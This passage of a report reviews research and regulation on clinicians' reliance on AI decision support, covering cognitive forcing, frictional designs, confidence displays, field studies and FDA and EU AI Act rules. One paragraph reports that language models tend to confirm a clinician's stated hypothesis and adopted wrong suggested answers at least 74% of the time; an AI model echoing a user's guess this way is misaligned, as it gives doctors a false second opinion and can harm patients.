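*Cognitive forcing* adds a step that makes people stop and think before they can use the advice. Usually people must enter their own answer first. For example, a doctor using a sepsis monitor would read the record and enter an estimate of the risk before the flag appeared. Other designs impose a short wait. These steps are meant to keep the doctor from anchoring on the AI's answer and to make any disagreement visible.

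In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people check the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it compared with ordinary explanations. The participants, who were not clinicians, gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Answering first can also make people resist good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 volunteers solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence in the first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching. The volunteers were right only 37% of the time on their own, and the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

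Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues argue in *Dialogical AI for cognitive bias mitigation in medical diagnosis* (2026) that current language models tend to confirm a clinician's hypothesis when they should challenge it. If a doctor types "pneumonia" into a chat and then asks for the model's opinion, the reply is hardly an independent second opinion. In the hint tests by Afolabi and colleagues, models adopted a wrong suggested answer at least 74% of the time. A developer who wants the doctor to answer first should therefore hide that answer from the model.

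The extra step takes time with every patient, even when the doctor and the AI agree. In the earlier worked example, they agreed on 70 of 100 patients, so for most patients the first answer would have changed nothing.

### Making a case for each diagnosis

*Evaluative AI* presents evidence for and against the possible decisions and makes no recommendation. Such a tool for sepsis might list the findings that suggest sepsis beside those that suggest a clot in the lung. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, use the broader term *frictional AI* for any design that deliberately adds effort to discourage mindless reliance. Such a design might slow the software down, offer several answers, or withhold advice on a patient unlike those in the training data. Cabitza and colleagues suspect that software that gives ready-made answers makes doctors dependent and erodes their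 skills, but acknowledge that this needs stronger evidence.

In a test of one frictional design, 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. After a doctor entered a diagnosis, the software showed three similar X-rays from past patients, two with the same diagnosis and one with the opposite. The doctor could then change the answer. The figures below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

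| | 10 specialists | 6 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing similar cases | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 10 | 1 |
| Right answers lost | 2 | 3 |

Overall accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Cabitza and colleagues report that this gain was not significant (p = 0.53), although Ud Din and colleagues call it significant. Even a test of only the 16 changed answers, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse, gives a p-value of about 0.21. Residents rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did, but no resident became more accurate.

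Withholding the AI's recommendation keeps doctors from over-relying on it, but they also lose any benefit from it. The neurosurgeons in an earlier experiment gained 5.2 percentage points from the AI's prediction alone. The orthopaedic experiment had no condition with an ordinary recommendation, so it can't show which effect is larger. Similar cases can also mislead doctors. For one X-ray with a hard-to-see fracture, the software retrieved images of patients without fractures.

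The other design that Ud Din and colleagues count as a success is the "judicial" protocol. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to diagnose 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with two heat maps of the same image, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting no fracture. The doctor decided between them like a judge hearing two lawyers. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, explains that the arguments in this protocol are meant to persuade and need not be factual. The protocol therefore does not aim for explanations that are faithful to the model.

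Doctors were at least as accurate with the two maps as without them. Experienced doctors improved on complex cases (p = 0.045), but less experienced doctors had no significant gain. Fregosi suspects that interpreting two explanations overloaded the less experienced group. Only 57% of usefulness ratings were favourable.

The experiment compared the judicial protocol only with doctors working alone, although Ud Din and colleagues write that the protocol improved accuracy and the calibration of trust compared with a single prediction. Fregosi describes a comparison with a single recommendation as a next step, with at least 50 clinicians and medical students. Each would assess five cases with a single recommendation, which would be right 80% of the time, and five with two competing diagnoses. Fregosi expects higher accuracy with the single recommendation, but hopes the competing diagnoses will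 make doctors feel more responsible for their decisions. Each person would see only one wrong recommendation, so the experiment would be a fairly weak test of over-reliance.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

Software can show clinicians how far to trust a recommendation instead of withholding it. The simplest way is to display a confidence score, such as "pneumonia, 90%". That score is well calibrated if 90% of the predictions given it are correct. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues compared well-calibrated scores with poorly calibrated ones. According to Fregosi's summary, well-calibrated scores improved accuracy and reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, while poorly calibrated scores led people to follow bad advice and disregard good advice. A hospital would therefore need to check the scores' calibration on its own patients before displaying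 them.

#### Accuracy on similar cases

The software can also display how often it was right on past cases like the current one. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues recommend this to physicians based on their study of 272 participants, who were not clinicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes the same experiment. The researchers recruited US adults online and asked them to guess whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year, a task they chose partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expertise.

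To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by features such as education and working hours. The screen showed the AI's accuracy for the person's group, for example 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. Each participant judged 40 people and learned after each answer whether it was right.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
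|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, which is a poor baseline because the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning participants at random. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding accuracy on similar people raised the share of correct answers by 2.5 percentage points, or one answer in 40. With about 54 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. Adding the confidence score helped slightly more, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer showing accuracy on similar people.

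Gurney and colleagues consider the AI's accuracy on similar people especially valuable to show when the AI is wrong but confident. But in Behzad and colleagues' analysis, showing either this accuracy or a confidence score made people less likely to accept errors when the figure was low and more likely to accept them when it was high. The researchers had chosen cases in which the two figures were either both high or both low, so people could not have spotted a confident error from either figure. People accepted these errors slightly less often when shown accuracy on similar people than when shown confidence scores, but the difference was not significant.

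#### A traffic light from other models

Checking advice with other software could catch some errors that an AI presents confidently. In the traffic-light trial, 72 physicians who had completed AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

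Reviewers who did not know which physicians had seen the cues scored the diagnostic reasoning. The 7.6-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The average score also can't show whether physicians rejected more of the errors or accepted more of the good advice. Some may simply have followed the light, relying on three other AIs instead of the first. Those physicians would miss an error if all the models made the same mistake and the light was green.

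### What clinicians ask for

In interviews, clinicians tend to ask for help using the advice, as Mingels and Penders found in the Netherlands. The AI experts in the same study put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The information clinicians needed depended on their role and the clinical situation. With a sepsis flag, for example, a nurse might need to know whom to call and how soon, and a physician whether to give antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an AI's errors.

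Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Six of the 14 linked the need for explanations to the complexity of the patient or the decision. Two linked it to experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff needed explanations most. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less as clinicians learn how useful it is.

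Human-centred design starts from such needs. Designers interview clinicians or watch them work, build a rough prototype, and revise it after clinicians have tried it. In one project, 21 physicians and nurses compared five displays of a child's risk of dying in intensive care. They asked for the risk as a percentage and for the direction of each trend. In *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues found 11 studies of this kind. Four involved clinicians before the design began, and two of those consulted only two people at that stage. Another four compared explanation techniques by testing them with users, but no study did both.

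The studies that compared techniques relied on questionnaires, interviews and focus groups. Clinicians can report in these that a graph is confusing or that an alert arrives at the wrong moment, but not whether a display helps them catch the AI's errors, because they don't notice the errors they miss.

In Rahman and colleagues' interviews, clinicians saw correct warnings that a patient was deteriorating, each with two lists of contributing factors from different explanation methods. For one patient, the first list put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, and the second left it out. Such disagreements did not greatly worry the clinicians as long as the warning was accurate. But a clinician on a ward doesn't yet know whether a warning is accurate, and a contradiction between two explanations might be a reason to check. The residents who liked the similar X-rays but did not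 benefit from them are another example of clinicians' preferences not matching what improves their performance.

### When the extra effort is worth it

Clinicians who dislike a design may ignore the software or click through the extra step without thinking. Extra steps can also raise cognitive load, which leaves less attention for the patient. A hospital that chose software by satisfaction scores might reject the designs that best prevent over-reliance. But the residents' ratings show that not everyone dislikes extra effort, and an irritating design is not necessarily safer.

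The most common response is to require a check only in doubtful cases. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and clinicians take two minutes to check each one and catch half of the errors they check. Checking everything takes 200 minutes and catches five errors, or one every 40 minutes. If the software can flag 20 doubtful recommendations that include six of the errors, checking only those takes 40 minutes and catches three errors, or one about every 13 minutes.

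The drawback is that four errors go through unchecked, so selective checking depends on how well its trigger identifies errors. Clinicians may even scrutinise the unchecked recommendations less than before, because the software did not prompt them to check. This happened in the income experiment, where people became more willing to accept errors that came with high confidence.

The clinician's doubt could be another trigger. In the experiment with similar X-rays, doctors' confidence in their first diagnosis correlated with accuracy (0.48), and Cabitza and colleagues suggest using such ratings to adjust the friction. This would miss cases where the doctor and the AI are both confident and wrong.

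Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, proposes a framework that combines selective checks with protection of clinicians' skills. The software would remove needless effort, such as reading duplicated information, but leave clinicians to weigh the alternatives and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. It would not declare their reasoning adequate, because that would replace the judgement it is meant to support. Greengrass predicts that clinicians who do more of this reasoning while using AI will perform better without it, and proposes periodic assessments without AI to test this. No data yet support the framework.

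### Training

Training could reduce over-reliance without adding a step to every decision, but there is little evidence that it does. Flawed advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, and the trained physicians in the traffic-light trial still benefited from the cues. Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat.

AI can also help teach medicine itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments in which medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer. AI input improved their accuracy whether they received it during training or during later practice. Better diagnosticians should be better at recognising wrong advice, but the gain in accuracy alone does not show that the novices became better at this.

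A more direct approach would be to have clinicians practise on cases that include known AI errors and to tell them immediately which errors they had accepted. Participants in the income experiment received feedback after every answer, whereas a doctor may learn days later, or never, that a recommendation was wrong. A trial of such training would need to include an untrained control group and report results separately for right and wrong advice, because training that only made clinicians suspicious of AI would also make them reject good advice.

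## Use in clinical practice and what regulators require

There is hardly any direct evidence for or against the fifth premise, that explanations also work in routine care. The few field studies suggest that clinicians often set aside advice that conflicts with their own judgement, so explanations have little chance to help or harm. Yet rules in the US and the European Union assume that clinicians can examine an AI's advice and overrule it. Experiments support that assumption mainly where clinicians can compare the advice with facts they already have.

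### How far experiments are from a hospital ward

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings, and only 2 took place in real clinical environments. One study followed clinicians over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI.

In a typical experiment, a radiologist reads a set of images in one sitting, with nobody waiting for the result. On a ward, a sepsis flag may appear while the doctor is prescribing for another patient, and a nurse may call the doctor away before the doctor can open the explanation. Such interruptions probably make explanations less useful than they are in experiments. But the doctor can also examine the patient or ask a colleague, and after a year of using the software has some idea how often it is wrong. Over-reliance in routine care could therefore be higher or lower than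 the rates measured in experiments.

### What happened in hospitals

Ud Din and colleagues classify 4 of the 51 imaging studies they reviewed as evaluations in prospective clinical use. In one of them, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while assessing chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia during their normal work. According to the review, the model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

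That result is hard to interpret. An accurate model will often agree with the physician, who then has no reason to change the decision. The informative cases are the disagreements, but the review does not report how many there were or whether the physician or the model was right. The physicians also received the prediction and the heat map together, so the study can't isolate the heat map's effect.

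Ud Din and colleagues call this the only real-time prospective deployment, although their own classification includes three others. In one, on narrowed neck arteries, researchers at three centres reported a significant improvement in diagnosis with explainable AI. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases, but that opinion doesn't show whether their decisions improved. The review found almost no data on patient outcomes.

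Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments that measured patients' outcomes, one to prevent blood clots in children in hospital and one to support triage in emergency departments. By their account, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and outcomes did not change. The earlier worked example shows the effect of such under-reliance. A clinician who rejected all 30 conflicting recommendations would have been right about 75 patients out of 100, the same as without AI. The AI would never lead that clinician into an error, but the hospital would gain nothing from buying the software.

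Clinicians may accept advice more readily when it lets them finish a task. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes interviews and focus groups with doctors whose software sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal. Doctors liked being able to send patients home sooner when the software classified an X-ray as normal. Some preferred to wait for the radiologist when it classified one as abnormal, because developers had set the software to miss as little as possible, which caused many false alarms.

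Doctors in the programme found the heat map useful for locating a single abnormality. They were most willing to act early when the software labelled a film normal, but the heat map protected them least in these cases because a film wrongly labelled normal has no mark to check. One doctor acknowledged that a few patients might have to come back if nobody noticed the AI's mistake.

Few field studies have measured effort. In one that did, covered in Gong and colleagues' review, staff in a paediatric emergency department rated their workload higher after a sepsis alert arrived. The study measured the effect of the whole alert, so it can't show whether showing reasons alongside it would have made the work easier or harder.

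### When clinicians disregard the advice

Advice that clinicians reject can still affect care. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 qualitative studies of AI that works from patient records. They had planned to include only studies of software in clinical use but found too few, so they added studies of tests and mock-ups. Eight of the 21 studies covered software in clinical use.

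Six studies reported that some clinicians who disagreed with the AI went back to the patient's record, consulted a colleague, ordered tests or monitored the patient more closely. Four of these studies concerned software in real use. With a diabetes tool in Singapore, for example, a senior physician described searching the patient's history whenever the tool's colour-coded suggestion conflicted with the treatment plan, though the physician might still keep the plan afterwards.

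Parsons and colleagues use these accounts to challenge an assumption they find in guidance from the World Health Organization, that AI adds little when clinicians disregard its results. Their objection is reasonable, because a hospital that only counted overrides would record the Singapore physician's search as a failure of the software. But a second look can also mean more testing. A doctor who ordered one blood test for every flag in the trial of Bayesian Health's monitor would have ordered nearly nine tests for each flag that came within a day of the onset of sepsis. The interviews also can't show how often clinicians took a second look or whether it improved care.

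Other clinicians did not act on the advice. An emergency physician said of one sepsis score that "most of us ignore it" because it did not help with the next step. Clinicians across the studies wanted to know which factors had driven a prediction, mainly so that they could act on them. One anaesthetist, for example, wanted to know what blood pressure would lower the risk. An explanation that names the patient's age does not help with that, even if it is faithful, because clinicians cannot change a patient's age. In six of the studies, three of them about software in use, clinicians lacked the time to use all the software's features.

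Clinicians who already work with AI still want to understand it. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues, 2024) covers 25 studies from nine countries of machine-learning tools in routine use. In many of the studies, professionals worried that they did not understand the AI's outputs or the reasons for those outputs. Some thought the AI improved their decisions, some thought it only confirmed what they had already concluded, and others did not find it useful.

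### How use changes over time

How clinicians use a tool in their first week may reveal little about how they will use it in the second year. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) studied this question for decision support in general in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*. There is very little evidence for AI. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that followed clinicians over time, in which they adhered more and more closely to clinical guidelines during two weeks with the software. Two weeks is long enough to learn the interface, but probably too short for complacency to develop.

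Longer use may also erode skill. Parsons and colleagues cite a study at several colonoscopy centres that found early signs of skill loss in doctors who had used AI guidance for some time. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that examined whether clinicians grow tired of explanations or learn over months when to trust the software.

The software changes as well. An Austrian hospital introduced a tool that gave the risk of delirium as a percentage, but staff found the percentage hard to act on, so it was soon replaced with three risk levels. The developers of a sepsis alert changed its timing to match when clinicians assess the patient. An experiment on the first version of either tool would not describe what staff use now.

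### The US test of independent review

Independent review of the advice is one of four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act, and software that supports clinical decisions is a medical device unless it meets all of them. As FDA interprets them in its guidance of 29 January 2026, exempt software must meet these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
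2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and practice guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers disclose much more than the reasons for one output. They should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients. For each patient, the software should flag problems such as missing or unexpected values. FDA warns against information overload and recommends presenting the facts that matter most to the decision first. Some developers may also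 need to test whether users can carry out the review.

The agency's examples show where it draws the line.

| Software for health professionals | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment options for kidney failure, matched to a practice guideline | Exempt, with full disclosure | The doctor has time to compare the patient with the guideline |
| Future cardiovascular risk, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The professional considers the prediction with no emergency |
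| The same risk over the next 24 hours | Device | The event is imminent |
| Follow-up options after a mammogram report, from a model trained on 100,000 cases | Device | The developer does not disclose the inputs, details of the data or the key variables |
| An alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Detection of abnormalities on a scan | Device | It analyses an image |

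Software that fails the test of independent review can still reach hospitals, but FDA regulates it as a device. Both sepsis products described at the start of this report reached hospitals this way. FDA also regulates software that reads images as a device, however well the software's output is explained, and 29 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used images or video. Most experiments on explanations therefore concern software that would be regulated as a device even if it passed the test.

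Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but did not define "time-critical". A prediction for the next 24 hours is too urgent to qualify for exemption, but software that suggests intravenous fluids from a patient's daily blood results can qualify.

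The revision was part of a push for lighter regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. FDA published the main changes on 6 January without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size. The 29 January version made only a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

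### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires regulated software to be transparent, whereas under US law transparency can exempt software from regulation. Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is broader than explaining each output, since it includes information about a system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their recommendations.

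Neither article yet applies to hospital software, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among those products. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* explains that the high-risk rules cover most medical devices with AI, in addition to existing device law, and that the previous date was 2 August 2027. According to a European Parliament summary, the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first.

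### Whether clinicians can do what the rules assume

FDA's fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer does not have to show that clinicians read the disclosures or catch errors with them. The number of errors caught depends both on what the developer discloses and on how often clinicians review the recommendations. If they review one recommendation in five, chosen without regard to risk, they catch only a fifth of the errors they would find by reviewing every one.

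This matters most for exempt software, because the clinician's review replaces the agency's. If clinicians skip that review, the advice may reach a patient without anyone outside the company having examined it.

Some disclosures make an AI recommendation much easier to review than others. In the FDA's kidney example, the doctor can compare the patient's results with the criteria in a guideline. The CORA assistant experiment suggests that this kind of check can work, since physicians who found no support in the cited passages almost always kept their own correct answer. A list of influential variables is a weaker safeguard. The FDA faults the mammogram software partly for omitting the key variables, but the clinicians in Pavia who saw such lists still agreed with most of the wrong predictions.

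General information about how a model works probably helps least during patient care. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that compared this information with explanations of individual outputs. The explanations improved performance in one study and increased agreement with the AI in the other.

FDA has a stronger case for treating urgent decisions separately. It holds that automation bias increases when time is short, citing a 2004 aeronautics conference paper. The evidence from clinicians is mixed, as the countdown in the pathology experiment showed. In another study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made unaided clinicians less accurate, but clinicians with AI relied on its advice and did as well as colleagues without a limit. Relying on the AI was right in that study, but it would have done harm if the advice had been wrong. It makes sense for FDA to review urgent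 software in advance if nobody will have time to check its advice during use.

Some evidence also supports separating recommendations from directives. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians agreed with an AI more often when its output gave an instruction than when it described the situation neutrally. Wording can therefore change how much the software influences clinicians, even if the evidence behind the advice is the same.

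Article 14's requirement that people stay aware of automation bias may achieve little if hospitals meet it with a warning or a course. Physicians in Pakistan who had received AI training still scored lower when the recommendations were flawed, whereas cues beside each recommendation helped in the traffic-light trial. These results suggest that developers should build the reminder into the display.

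Ud Din and colleagues criticize rules that require AI used in clinics to be explainable, arguing that nothing in the evidence supports the assumption that any explanation makes AI safer. Their criticism is fair for heat maps, which most of their studies tested. It applies less to the FDA's list, which also covers missing data, validation results and the match between patients and guidelines. Researchers have hardly tested whether disclosing these helps clinicians catch errors.

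### Disclosure for buyers, auditors and courts

Regulators could defend disclosure even if it never changed a bedside decision, because a hospital choosing between two products needs to know whether the developers tested them on patients like its own. The software in FDA's mammogram example fails partly because the developer does not disclose how the cases were distributed across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. A hospital's purchasing committee would want the same facts, and it can spend weeks reviewing a validation study that a doctor has no time to read.

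Auditors need a record of the inputs and any missing values. With that record, a hospital could discover that the software misses more cases in one group of patients than in another. After an injury, a court could use it to determine whether the developer concealed a weakness or the hospital used the software on the wrong patients. Explanations of individual outputs help here only if they accurately reflect how the model produced those outputs.

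Disclosure can also shift blame onto clinicians. If the law assumes that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, a doctor who had 30 seconds to decide may find it harder to argue that the software was at fault. Hospitals could reduce that unfairness by recording how much time staff had and what the screen displayed, as well as what the developer disclosed in the manual.
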